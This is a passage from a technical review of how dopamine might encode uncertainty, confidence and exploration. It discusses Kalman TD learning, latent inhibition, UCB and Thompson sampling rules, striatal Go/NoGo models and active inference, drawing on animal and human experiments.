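In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) let rats press levers to hear the sounds. The rats pressed more for B than for D, but no more for A than for C, even though they later went to the food cup when they heard A. In a second experiment, rats learned that B predicted food before they heard A followed by B, and these rats did work to hear A. If sensory preconditioning stored value in A, as Kalman TD implies, the first group should have worked for it too. The result is also hard to explain by model-based inference, because rats that could infer a value for A might be expected to work for it. Sharpe and colleagues suggest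 that the dopamine response to A may not signal an error about value.

Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, changed the value of the food instead. They injected some rats with lithium chloride right after the rats ate sugar pellets, which made them avoid the pellets. Other rats were injected a day later and did not develop the aversion. When A next sounded, the averse rats went to the food cup less. Kalman TD stores A's value as a number with no record of which food it came from, so an aversion learned when neither A nor B was present should not have changed it.

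Model-based inference therefore explains these rats' behavior better. Backward blocking provides stronger support for Kalman TD's covariances, which Dayan and Kakade introduced to explain it. But they note that the effect, though robust in people, doesn't appear in every animal procedure.

### Slower learning about a familiar cue

An animal that has often encountered a cue without consequences learns more slowly when the cue starts to predict something. This effect is called latent inhibition. Young, Joseph and Gray showed in 1993 that rats exposed to a cue before conditioning responded to it more weakly afterwards, both in behaviour and in dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum.

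Ordinary TD learning cannot produce this. Its learning rate is fixed, and during the earlier exposure the agent expects no reward and gets none, so the error is zero and the value doesn't change.

In Kalman TD, each presentation of a cue without a reward is evidence that the cue is worth about nothing, so uncertainty shrinks even when the error is zero. With the settings in the table, the learning rate on the first rewarded trial is 0.12 after ten such presentations, compared with 0.50 for a new cue. After ten rewarded trials, the familiar cue has a value of 0.67 and the new one 0.92. The dopamine response therefore takes longer to move from the reward to the familiar cue.

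Drift also explains why a pause between the two phases weakens latent inhibition. Uncertainty about the cue grows during the pause, which raises the learning rate again.

On the first rewarded trial, δ is 1 for both cues, but λ is smaller for the familiar one, so the scaled error δ̄ is 0.88 after the familiar cue and 0.50 after the new one. If dopamine signals δ̄, the reward itself should produce a larger burst after the familiar cue, even though the animal learns less from it.

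An older theory explains the slower learning without Bayesian calculation. Pearce and Hall proposed in 1980 that the learning rate for a cue increases with the size of recent prediction errors, whether positive or negative. Repeated exposure without surprises would then lower the learning rate. Slower learning alone therefore cannot show that animals track a posterior variance.

Dopamine recordings from the exposure phase raise a harder problem for Kalman TD. Kutlu and colleagues (2022) found that new, neutral stimuli evoke dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice and that this response fades as the mice get used to them. When the researchers used light to alter the response during this phase, later learning also changed, in a direction that depended on the alteration. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* reports a similar decline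 in 14 rats hearing neutral sounds. In Kalman TD, the reward prediction error is zero throughout this phase, and dopamine plays no part in reducing uncertainty about the cue. The model explains why learning slows but does not include a dopamine signal that contributes to the slowing.

### Similar responses to very different rewards

The third puzzle is the size of the dopamine response to a reward. Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005) recorded dopamine neurons while animals learned several cues. Each cue was followed by its own fixed amount of liquid half the time and by nothing the other half. The amounts differed as much as tenfold, but the rise in firing when the liquid came was almost the same after every cue.

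In ordinary TD learning, a cue followed by a reward of size m on half of trials comes to have a value of m/2. Each reward then produces an error of m − m/2 = m/2, so a tenfold larger reward should produce a tenfold larger error.

Dividing by λ could even out the responses, but only if λ is larger for cues with larger rewards. In the basic model it isn't, because the covariance update ignores the rewards. Cues that have appeared equally often have the same λ, whether they give a drop or ten drops. Gershman therefore added a rule by which the agent estimates each weight's volatility, meaning how much it drifts. If q is the drift variance of one weight, and h is that weight's entry in the list above, then

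Δq = ηh²(δ̄² − 1/λ)

where η, which Gershman set at 0.1, controls how fast the estimate changes. The estimate rises when the squared error δ² is larger than λ, the agent's own forecast of it, and falls when the squared error is smaller. Large rewards that come half the time produce large errors, so the agent concludes that the cue's value is changing quickly. That raises λ, which shrinks the scaled error. In Gershman's simulation, the responses to the different rewards matched the flat pattern in the recordings.

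This match depends on how far λ has adjusted. With long training, λ approaches the average squared error, which grows roughly with the square of the reward. A reward ten times as large then produces an error ten times as large but a divisor about a hundred times as large, so the response is about a tenth the size. Dividing by the standard deviation, √λ, would keep the responses nearly equal however long the training lasted.

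The rule also treats random variation in rewards as a change in their underlying value. Rewards in the experiment were unpredictable, but their probabilities were stable, so large errors should have been attributed to noise. Because the model fixes the noise variance at 1, it can attribute them only to drift in the weights. Its learning rate for a large reward therefore rises towards 1, and the expected value jumps towards the most recent reward. An agent that estimated the noise instead could scale its errors without this side effect.

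Tobler and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that dopamine neurons adapt their limited range of firing rates to the available rewards, as sensory neurons adapt to the range of stimuli they receive. This would even out the responses even if the animal had no belief about volatility. Preuschoff and Bossaerts had also suggested in 2007 that uncertainty scales dopamine errors. Gershman credits them with essentially the same idea but notes that they did not propose how the brain would calculate the scaling term.

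### A circuit in the orbitofrontal cortex

Tracking every covariance is computationally demanding. Gershman's simulations divided each cue into four time steps, so the four sounds in the preconditioning experiment require a 16 × 16 covariance matrix. He suggests that the brain may reduce the number of dimensions first, and he adapts a network from Dayan and Kakade that approximates the matrix without storing it explicitly.

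The network passes the input h to a layer of units, y, that excite or inhibit one another through connections B:

τ dy/dt = −y + h + By

Here τ sets how fast the activity changes. The activity soon settles at y = (I − B)⁻¹h. A learning rule weakens connections between units that are active together, and over long experience (I − B)⁻¹ comes to approximate the average covariance matrix. The settled activity is then approximately α, the vector of learning rates. The brain would not need a separate signal to adjust the learning rates, because the activity of these units would already determine how much each weight changes.

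Gershman places the layer in the orbitofrontal cortex, with connections to reward-predicting neurons in the ventral striatum. The network predicts reward from its initial activity, before the units have influenced one another, and learns from the settled activity. This early prediction fits the speed of phasic dopamine, but it makes the scaled error harder to explain. Dividing by λ requires α, which the network has not yet produced when the dopamine burst begins, so dopamine neurons would need an estimate of λ from another source.

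Dayan and Kakade found that their network's approximation gets the direction of weight changes right but not their size. The network also estimates a long-run average, whereas latent inhibition depends on uncertainty falling over a few trials.

Removing the connections between units turns the model into ordinary TD learning with fixed learning rates. In Gershman's simulation, this "lesion" abolished the response to A but not the response to B. He compares this result with an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2012), in which rats without a working orbitofrontal cortex showed the same pattern.

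The timing of that experiment weakens the comparison. Sadacca, Wied and colleagues (2018) explain in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference* that Jones and colleagues inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex during the final test. Under Kalman TD, A would already have its value by then. Since the network predicts reward from its initial activity, removing the connections between units at that point should not affect the response to A. The result makes more sense if the rats need the orbitofrontal cortex to infer A's value during the test.

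The results of an experiment by Hart and colleagues fit the circuit better. They used light to silence the orbitofrontal cortex of 21 rats only while the rats heard the sound pairs. These rats later learned about B normally but responded no more to A than to C. The circuit would produce this result because it could not learn the covariance while the orbitofrontal cortex was silenced. A model-based account in which the orbitofrontal cortex learns which sound follows which would also predict this result.

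Recordings from the same region are also consistent with either learned covariances or a map of the order of events. Gershman had predicted that in sensory preconditioning, presenting one cue of a pair would activate orbitofrontal neurons selective for the other. Sadacca and colleagues recorded 266 orbitofrontal neurons before any sound had been paired with a reward. The correlation between the neurons' responses to the paired sounds A and B was 0.74, compared with 0.16 for C and B, which were never paired. By the second day, a computer program trained to identify the sounds from the neurons' activity had become more likely to confuse the two members of a pair.

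On balance, studies of people favour inference at the test. *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions* (2020) found that non-invasive brain stimulation impaired behaviour that relied on inferred outcomes but not behaviour that relied on experienced ones. In *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference* (2020), a preconditioned cue evoked activity patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex that corresponded to both the cue it had been paired with and the expected reward. Inference at the test would require this chain of associations, whereas Kalman TD needs only a stored value.

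### Predictions made in advance

Gershman simulated only experiments that had already been published, so his simulations show that Kalman TD can produce the results, not that it would have predicted them. He kept the main settings from his 2015 paper, which left less room to tune the model to the dopamine data. But he needed volatility updating to explain the flat responses, and he compared the direction of effects, not their size. In the 2015 paper, he left testing the model's quantitative predictions to future research.

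One of Gershman's predictions about dopamine would distinguish Kalman TD from ordinary TD learning. Suppose a light that predicts food has blocked learning about a sound. An experimenter then shows the light alone, without food, until the animal stops expecting any. Behavioural experiments have found that animals then respond more to the sound. In Kalman TD, this happens because the weights of the light and the sound have a negative covariance, so lowering the light's weight raises the sound's. The sound should then evoke a burst of dopamine, even though the animal has had no further training with it. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex should abolish that burst.

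## Theory: how uncertainty can guide exploration

An agent that tracks posterior variances, as Kalman TD does, still needs a rule for using them to choose between options. The upper confidence bound rule adds a bonus to each option's estimated value that grows with its uncertainty, while Thompson sampling makes choices more variable when uncertainty is greater.

### One choice under two rules

Suppose a player can press either of two levers for points. Each lever's payoffs vary around its own average with a variance of 10, and the averages vary from lever to lever with a variance of 100. The player has pressed lever A ten times and estimates its average at 6, and has pressed lever B once and estimates its average at 5. By Bayes' rule, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 1 for A and 3 for B.

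The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule scores each option as Q + θσ, where Q is the estimated value, σ is the standard deviation of that estimate and θ sets the size of the uncertainty bonus. With θ = 1, A scores 7 and B scores 8, so the player presses B. If the estimate for B stays at 5, the player presses B twice more. By then B's standard deviation has fallen to 1.8 and its score to 6.8, so the player goes back to A.

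Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, has no bonus. The agent draws one number at random from its posterior distribution for each option and chooses the option with the highest draw. If the draws are 6.4 for A and 7.1 for B, the player presses B this time, but fresh draws on the next trial may favour A. The chance of choosing A is

P(A) = Φ((Q_A − Q_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)) = Φ(1/√10) = 0.62

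where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. By the player's own beliefs, 0.62 is also the probability that A really is the better lever.

UCB as described always picks the higher score, so modellers usually add some random noise to make it comparable with real behaviour. If the noise on each score has a standard deviation of e, then

P(A) = Φ((Q_A − Q_B + θ(σ_A − σ_B)) / (e√2))

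The table uses θ = 1 and e = 1, with the estimates still at 6 for A and 5 for B.

| σ for A | σ for B | Chance of choosing A under UCB | Chance of choosing A under Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 1 | 3 | 24% | 62% |
| 3 | 3 | 76% | 59% |
| 3 | 1 | 98% | 62% |

UCB can make the player prefer the lever with the lower estimate. Thompson sampling can do this only when there are more than two options. For example, suppose the player is nearly certain that A is worth 5.1, while B and C each have an estimate of 5 with a standard deviation of 3. Thompson sampling then picks A only 26% of the time and B and C 37% each, because it picks A only when the draws for B and C are both below about 5.1.

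Neither rule depends on how many choices remain, even though that number determined whether the new lever was worth trying in the earlier example. A UCB player would still press B on the last trial, when the information can't improve any later choice.

### Telling the two kinds of exploration apart

In 2018 Gershman put both rules into a single probit model, which means that it passes a weighted sum through Φ. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* uses it to predict people's choices trial by trial:

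P(choose 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

Here V = Q₁ − Q₂ is the value difference, RU = σ₁ − σ₂ is the relative uncertainty and TU = √(σ₁² + σ₂²) is the total uncertainty. The model is UCB when w₃ = 0 and Thompson sampling when only w₃ is nonzero. It behaves much like softmax when only w₁ is nonzero.

Collecting the terms that contain V shows what each kind of uncertainty does:

P(choose 1) = Φ(w₂RU + (w₁ + w₃/TU)V)

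The choice probability forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against V. RU adds the same amount at every V, so it shifts the curve sideways. TU scales V, so it changes the slope and has no effect where V = 0. In the lever example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, a UCB player is indifferent only when A's estimate is 2 points higher than B's. A Thompson player is indifferent when the estimates are equal, whatever the standard deviations, but as both standard deviations rise from 1 to 3, the slope inside Φ falls from 0.71 to 0.24.

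To separate directed from random exploration, experimenters need some choices where one option is much less certain than the other, and some where both are about equally uncertain but their total uncertainty varies from choice to choice.

*Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, by Yuhao Wang and colleagues, points out that no rule that scores each option separately can produce the equation, although *Dissociable neural correlates* describes it as the exact form of the simplest hybrid of the two rules. If an agent added a bonus to each Thompson draw, its choice probability would be Φ((V + θRU)/TU), so the bonus would also lose influence as total uncertainty rose. The probit weights therefore describe how people behave better than they describe what a brain circuit computes.

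### Novelty as a bonus

Dopamine neurons could influence RU's part of the equation by making unfamiliar options more attractive. Kutlu and colleagues' finding that new stimuli evoke dopamine release fits this idea. Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan proposed in 2002 that dopamine neurons combine the reward prediction error with bonuses that encourage exploration. In the simplest version, a novelty bonus n is added to the reward:

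δ = r + n + γV(next) − V(now)

An unfamiliar tone with a bonus of 0.5 produces a prediction error of +0.5 even though no reward follows. But the agent learns from the bonus as if it were a reward, so a cue that regularly came before new tones would gain value, which the agent would have to unlearn once the tones were familiar.

Kakade and Dayan also considered shaping bonuses, which avoid this problem. Each state gets an extra amount φ, and the error includes γφ(next) − φ(now) instead of n. If γ = 1 and φ is 0.5 during the tone and 0 otherwise, the bonus adds 0.5 to the error when the tone starts and subtracts 0.5 when it stops. The early burst can still draw the agent's attention, but the two amounts cancel, so the bonus doesn't change which course of action is best in the long run.

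Gershman and Niv (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a different interpretation of dopamine responses to novelty. In their model, people use what they know about the other options in an environment to predict how good a new one will be. If most levers in a room have been rewarding, a new lever probably will be too, so its appearance produces a positive prediction error. Unlike a fixed novelty bonus, this model predicts no dopamine burst when a new lever appears in a room full of bad ones. Generalisation can also explain neophobia, the avoidance of new things. Two experiments showed that people use such knowledge when they judge new options, but they measured only behaviour, not dopamine.

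Novelty also differs from uncertainty. A lever is no longer new after a press or two, but its average payoff may stay uncertain much longer if its payoffs vary widely. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* therefore uses a model with separate bonuses, one that grows with an option's uncertainty and one that applies only if the option is new. Without separate bonuses, a preference for new options could be mistaken for a preference for uncertain ones. The model also allows a small chance of picking any of the three options regardless of value.

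### Dopamine as a gain on choice

Dopamine could also affect the slope of the choice curve. Striatal neurons fall into two main groups, named after their dopamine receptors. D1 neurons promote actions through the direct pathway, and D2 neurons suppress them through the indirect pathway. Dopamine makes D1 neurons easier to excite and D2 neurons harder to excite.

In 2012, Mark Humphries, Mehdi Khamassi and Kevin Gurney simulated the whole basal ganglia circuit and treated its output as the probabilities of choosing each action. More tonic dopamine in the striatum concentrated the probabilities on the strongest action, and less dopamine spread them out. Tonic dopamine was in effect a gain on the competition between actions, much like β in softmax.

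If the gain multiplies both the value and the uncertainty bonus, a higher gain makes the choice curve steeper without moving the point of indifference, whereas a larger bonus moves that point. An experimenter who changed tonic dopamine could therefore, in principle, tell the two effects apart. Humphries and his co-authors also showed that a change in gain can look like a change in learning, since an animal with a low gain will choose the better option less often even if it has learned the values equally well.

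For gain to make exploration depend on uncertainty, something has to lower it when uncertainty is high. A gain proportional to 1/TU would give Thompson sampling. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* leaves open what makes this adjustment but suggests dopamine as a candidate, partly because tonic dopamine affects exploration in mice and dopamine affects song variability in birds.

Theorists also disagree about whether dopamine increases or decreases random exploration. In Gilbertson and Steele's model, tonic dopamine rises when rewards are uncertain, which makes the circuit less selective, so that several actions compete and the agent explores at random. An experiment on mice fits this direction better. According to *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, Beeler and colleagues found in 2010 that mice with genetically raised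 tonic dopamine explored more at random than normal mice. But a genetic increase that lasts for months may not have the same effect as one that comes and goes with uncertainty.

### Uncertainty about the best action

Gershman and Uchida make a broader but weaker claim, that policy uncertainty is "ultimately reflected in dopamine activity". This does not imply that dopamine measures policy uncertainty or determines how much an animal explores, although they include the control of exploration among the functions that a theory of dopamine should explain.

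For two options, V/TU determines how uncertain the agent is about which is better. In the lever example, the probability that A is better is 0.76 when both standard deviations are 1 and 0.59 when both are 3, so the entropy of this belief rises from 0.80 to 0.98 bits. Thompson sampling chooses A with these same probabilities.

Policy uncertainty can affect dopamine through the ordinary prediction error, because value depends on the policy. A player using Thompson sampling who presses A 76% of the time expects 5.76 points per press, while one who presses it 59% of the time expects 5.59. If each then receives 6 points, the less certain player has the larger error, 0.41 compared with 0.24. As with uncertainty about hidden states, policy uncertainty changes the error only by changing the expected reward. Active inference proposes a more direct link: dopamine signals the precision of beliefs about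 policies.

### How two striatal pathways could store uncertainty

UCB and Thompson sampling both need a measure of uncertainty for each option, and tracking it with a Kalman filter is demanding. Mikhael and Bogacz (2016), in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, show how the striatum might learn something similar from prediction errors alone. In their model, each action has a "Go" weight, G, on the connections from the cortex to D1 neurons, and a "NoGo" weight, N, on those to D2 neurons. The expected reward is G − N, and after each reward the weights change as follows:

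δ = r − (G − N)

G_new = G + α max(δ, 0) − dG

N_new = N + α max(−δ, 0) − dN

Positive errors strengthen G and negative errors strengthen N, while both weights decay by a fraction d on every trial. If a lever always gives the same reward, the errors are positive until learning is complete, so only G grows. If the reward varies, the agent keeps getting errors of both signs, so both weights grow. The difference between the weights therefore tracks the average reward, and their sum tracks how much the reward varies.

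The decay rate determines how well this works. The table shows roughly where the weights settle when α = 0.1, for a lever that always gives a reward of 5 and one that gives 2 or 8 equally often.

| Reward | Decay d | G − N | G + N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Always 5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 3 |

The sum G + N differs clearly between the two levers when decay is slow, but hardly at all when decay is fast, because G − N then settles well below the true average and even a reward that never varies keeps producing prediction errors. Mikhael and Bogacz acknowledge that slow decay also has drawbacks. The weights take longer to settle, and they become larger, which would take more energy to maintain.

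Dopamine enters the model when the agent chooses. Wang and colleagues use a later version of the learning rule in which Q = (G − N)/2 settles at the average reward and S = (G + N)/2 at the average distance from it. Because dopamine strengthens the D1 pathway and weakens the D2 pathway, the overall support T for an action, leaving out noise, is

T = ½(1 + λD)G − ½(1 − λD)N = Q + λDS

D is the dopamine level, measured from the point where the two pathways have equal influence, and λ sets the strength of its effect. Both levers in the table have Q = 5, but S is 0 for the certain one and 3 for the variable one. The certain lever therefore scores 5 at any dopamine level, while the variable lever scores 6.5 when λD = 0.5 and 3.5 when λD = −0.5. Mikhael and Bogacz use this effect of dopamine to explain why drugs that act on it change people's willingness to take risks.

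A preference for variable rewards is not the same as exploration. S measures aleatoric uncertainty, so the variable lever would appeal just as much after a thousand presses, when the agent had almost nothing left to learn about it.

### Adding novelty to the model

Wang and colleagues close this gap by dividing the spread by the square root of n, the number of times the agent has chosen the option. This is the usual formula for the uncertainty of an average, σ = S/√n. The striatal weights already provide S, so the circuit needs only a signal that shrinks as n grows. They propose that the brief dopamine response to novelty is that signal:

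D = (ν + ηZ)/√n

Here ν sets the average response, η sets how much it varies at random, and Z is a draw from a standard bell curve. Putting this into the equation for T gives

T = Q + λνσ + ληZσ

The average novelty response provides a UCB bonus, and its variability adds noise like that in Thompson sampling. If S = 3 and λν = 1, an option chosen nine times gets a bonus of 1 and an option chosen once gets 3, as for levers A and B at the start.

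The formula works only if the rewards are stable, since n never falls. If a lever's average reward could change, an animal that had not pressed it for a week should become less certain about it, but S/√n would stay the same. The equation also gives each option its own dopamine level, whereas a burst that spread through the striatum would favour every option, unless the animal considered them one at a time.

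To test the novelty signal, Wang and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 58 dopamine neurons from monkeys. The monkeys saw new pictures that predicted juice with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after a picture appeared, the neurons' firing declined as the monkeys saw the picture more often, but it did not depend on the probability of juice. Between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, the firing came to depend on that probability, as a prediction error should. The same neurons could therefore signal novelty first and expected reward a moment later.

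The decline resembled the proposed form but did not match it. Wang and colleagues fitted m + k/n^π to the average response, where n is the number of presentations, k/n^π is the part that fades and m is the part that never does. The best value of the exponent π was 0.79, significantly different from the ideal 0.5. With this exponent, the fading part would fall to a third of its first value by the fourth presentation, instead of half. The constant m was also significantly different from zero. In the model, such a constant leaves the agent with a lasting preference for variable rewards after it has learned their averages.

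Variability across the recorded neurons also fell as the pictures became familiar, and its correlation with the average response was 0.84. But Thompson-like exploration requires the overall dopamine signal to vary from one trial to the next, and differences between neurons could largely cancel out when their signals combine. The main recordings also came from a task without choices, so they could not show that a larger novelty response made a monkey more likely to choose a picture. A brief analysis of a two-choice task gave qualitatively similar results.

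### Tests on choices and in simulation

Wang and colleagues next fitted the model to choices from one of Gershman's experiments. People played 20 blocks of ten trials, choosing between two options whose payoffs had the variances used in the lever example. The parameters for the novelty response came from the monkey neurons and were not adjusted to fit the human choices.

The hybrid version of the model, with both directed and random exploration, fitted significantly better than versions with only one kind or neither. This was also true with a Kalman filter as the learning rule. The comparison between the two learning rules was less conclusive. Neither had a significant advantage in the versions with uncertainty-driven exploration under a criterion that penalises extra parameters heavily, but the basal ganglia model did better in every version under a more lenient criterion. Choices in such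 short blocks support a mixture of directed and random exploration, but they provide little evidence about how the brain computes the uncertainty that guides exploration.

Wang and colleagues used simulations to test how well the basal ganglia rule performs, not whether brains use it. They compared strategies by regret, the average reward lost by not choosing the best option, on five tasks. The hardest task had ten options, one of which was only slightly better than the rest. The basal ganglia rule performed best overall, although most strategies did about equally well in the easier two-option task. The simulations used only the UCB part of the model, because the other strategies have no random exploration. The results therefore support the idea that the average novelty response is a useful bonus, but they do not show whether its variability helps.

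### People searching for a maximum

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the highest point of an unknown function with few measurements. It extends UCB from a few separate options to a continuous range. A Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby points usually have similar values, gives every location an estimated value and a standard deviation. The searcher can then measure the location with the highest UCB score.

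Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification and exploration-exploitation trade-off in humans*, compared people's searches with this method. They counted a choice as rational if no other location offered both more expected improvement and more uncertainty. They took other choices as a sign of what they called "exasperated" exploration. Because this classification depends on how uncertainty is measured, they tried three measures and kept the one that made people look most rational. The agreement between people and the model is therefore less informative than if they had fixed the measure in advance.

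For the biology, Candelieri and colleagues cite Gershman's Bayesian account of dopamine and the work of Karl Friston and colleagues, which links exploration to entropy and exploitation to expected utility. They recorded only people's choices, not dopamine, so their results cannot favour either account. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* applies a similar Gaussian-process model to patients on and off medication, so the size of the uncertainty bonus can be compared between dopamine states.

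## Theory: entropy, expected utility and dopamine as confidence

The bonus and gain theories start from an agent's estimated values and describe how dopamine affects choices based on them. Active inference treats the choice itself as an inference. The agent infers which policy it is probably following, given the goals it expects to reach, and acts on that inference. The theory grew out of Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes living things as minimising "free energy", an upper limit on how surprising their observations are under their own model of the world. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2014) applied active inference to decisions in *The anatomy of choice* and proposed that dopamine signals an agent's confidence in its policies.

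### Goals as beliefs about where the agent will end up

In this theory, the agent's goals are prior beliefs about the state it will finish in, and it has no separate reward signal. An agent that wants food expects to end up fed and acts to make that happen. If C(s) is the prior probability of finishing in state s, the utility of that state is ln C(s). Utility is never above zero, and it is relative, because raising the prior probability of one final state makes the others less probable.

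A policy here is a planned sequence of actions. Let p(s) be the probability of finishing in state s if the agent follows the policy from its present position. The policy's value is the negative relative entropy between p and C:

Q = −Σ p(s) ln [p(s) / C(s)]

Relative entropy measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the best possible value is 0. Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, the sum splits into two parts:

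Q = −Σ p(s) ln p(s) + Σ p(s) ln C(s)

The left-hand part is the entropy of the final states, which favors policies that keep many outcomes possible, and the right-hand part is expected utility. The table applies the formula to three final states, using natural logarithms, so an even spread has an entropy of 1.10 nats (1.58 bits).

| Goals | Policy leads to | Entropy | Expected utility | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
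| 1/3 for each state | One state for certain | 0 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| 1/3 for each state | All three equally often | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | The preferred state for certain | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | All three equally often | 1.10 | −3.08 | −1.98 |

When goals are flat, every policy has the same expected utility, so the agent chooses by entropy and explores. It exploits when goals are sharp, because exploring would then lose more expected utility than it gains in entropy.

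Suppose the goals are of intermediate sharpness, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Getting the preferred state for certain scores ln 0.7 = −0.36, but a gamble with exactly those three probabilities scores 0. The agent therefore chooses the gamble, which misses its favourite outcome three times in ten, over getting that outcome for certain. An agent that maximised only expected utility would never do this. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in an earlier paper with the same main title, drew a milder prediction from the formula, that people choosing among outcomes of equal utility should keep the entropy high. They suggested testing this by varying entropy and expected utility independently.

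### Inferring precision

The agent chooses between policies with the softmax rule. Most models keep its parameter β fixed, but in active inference β is precision, the agent's confidence in its beliefs about policies, and the agent infers it afresh with each observation. With the settings in the 2013 paper,

β = 8 / (1 − Q̄)

where Q̄ is the average value of the available policies, weighted by how likely the agent is to follow each. The 8 comes from the agent's prior belief about precision. Because Q̄ is never above 0, precision can't exceed 8. It is 4 when Q̄ = −1 and 2 when Q̄ = −3. Precision thus measures how well the agent expects to meet its goals from where it is. It also affects which policies the agent expects to follow, and so affects Q̄, which means that the agent has to update its beliefs about policies and precision in turn until they settle.

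Precision multiplies all of Q, including the entropy term. The next table shows how this affects the choice between a certain outcome and an even spread at three levels of precision.

| Precision | Chance of choosing the spread, flat goals | Chance of choosing the spread, sharp goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 45% |
| 1 | 75% | 12% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

Raising precision makes the agent with flat goals explore more reliably and the agent with sharp goals exploit more reliably. Because only a change of goals reverses the preference, Friston and colleagues conclude that goals, not precision, set the balance between exploring and exploiting.

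This is partly a matter of definition. If choices drifted towards 50% as precision fell, an experimenter would call the change random exploration, as in the gain theory. But the precision theory also makes the substantive prediction that changing dopamine should not turn an agent that prefers varied outcomes into one that prefers a guaranteed outcome.

Precision also affects perception. When the agent works out which state it is in, it favours states from which its policies have high value, and precision sets how strong this preference is. Suppose the evidence leaves two states equally likely, but its policies' average value is 0.5 higher in one of them. A precision of 2 raises the belief in the better state from 50% to 73%, and a precision of 8 raises it to 98%. Friston and colleagues call this an optimism bias and suggest that it explains why dopamine neurons project to the prefrontal cortex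 as well as to the striatum. They also compare very low precision to the poverty of movement in Parkinson's disease and very high precision to the delusions of schizophrenia, but they offer these comparisons as metaphors, not tested explanations.

### Why changes in confidence resemble prediction errors

A cue that predicts a reward makes the agent's goals look more attainable, so precision jumps. When the reward arrives, the agent already expected it, and precision hardly changes. If the reward doesn't come, precision falls. Schultz and colleagues found this pattern in monkeys and explained it by the TD error.

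To compare precision with dopamine more directly, Friston and his co-authors assumed that the effect of each dopamine release fades exponentially. They then calculated the pattern of release that would produce the simulated precision. The calculated release depends on both the level of precision and how fast it is changing, so it shows a burst when precision jumps and then settles at a steady level. The model therefore gives phasic and tonic dopamine the same meaning, but the burst depends on the assumed fading as well as on the inference.

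The main simulation was a game of 16 trials. The agent starts with a low offer and can either accept it or wait for a high one. The risk that the low offer disappears grows from about 6% on the first trial to 40% on the eighth. Under the agent's goals, finishing with the high offer is 7.4 times as probable as finishing with the low one.

The 2013 paper describes two runs of this game. In one, the agent kept waiting because it expected to accept the low offer a few trials later, and its precision gradually fell. When a high offer appeared on the 11th trial, precision rose sharply. The agent accepted on the next trial, and precision stayed high. The offer's appearance produced a larger simulated burst than its acceptance, as TD learning would also predict.

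In the other run, the low offer disappeared early, and simulated dopamine dropped steeply. It then showed small, growing bursts on the remaining trials, although the agent could no longer win anything. TD learning predicts no such bursts, because the expected reward stays the same. They arose because every policy the modellers allowed involved accepting an offer at some point, so the agent became increasingly inclined to accept as the game neared its end. It is unclear whether the bursts should be treated as a prediction about dopamine or as a side effect of that restriction.

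Friston and Parr (2026) describe a clearer difference in *The phantastic organ*. If dopamine signals confidence in policies, information that helps an agent decide what to do should evoke a response even when it is not about reward. In *Synthetic Spatial Foraging*, a simulated agent searching for a hidden target showed dopamine bursts when it ruled out alternative routes, including one that would have reached the target in equally few moves. Ruling out an equally good route need not change the expected reward, so TD learning gives no reason to expect a burst. But a novelty bonus could also produce bursts without reward, so an experiment to separate the two explanations would have to use information that was useful but familiar.

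### Learning when dopamine is low, and false wins when it is high

In the 2013 and 2014 models, the agent already knew the task. *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* (FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston, 2015) added learning. On each trial, the simulated agent saw one of two cues, chose one of two actions, waited, and then won or did not win. It learned the chance of winning after each combination of cue and action by keeping a running count of the outcomes, so its beliefs changed less as observations accumulated. Precision does not directly affect this count.

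As the agent learned, its simulated dopamine response moved from the win to the cue without ever appearing during the delay between them. In the classic TD model, the error instead moves back through the delay step by step. FitzGerald and colleagues acknowledge that TD learning can produce the same jump if the agent keeps a fading memory of recent states and updates them all at once.

A simulation imitated a loss of dopamine by fixing precision at 0.1 for 32 trials. The agent appeared not to learn, because it chose almost at random. But once precision returned to normal, the agent performed about as well as one that had never been impaired. It had learned the chances of winning during the impaired trials but couldn't act on them.

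To simulate artificial stimulation, the researchers fixed precision at 16 just after an unsuccessful outcome. The agent inferred that it had won, because a win best explained its high confidence, and it learned from this false win. In a 48-trial simulation, it came to prefer an action that never won but always brought stimulation over one that won half the time.

The model can therefore accommodate experiments in which artificial dopamine bursts cause learning, even though it does not treat dopamine as a teaching signal. Unlike theories that do, it predicts that learning should continue when dopamine is absent, and that stimulating dopamine neurons should teach nothing if the neurons that receive the dopamine are otherwise inactive. FitzGerald and colleagues list several findings that the model does not explain, including dopamine's effects on effort and speed. It also fails to explain why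 animals learn to avoid situations in which researchers inhibit their dopamine neurons, since low precision should make them indifferent rather than averse.

### From entropy to information gain

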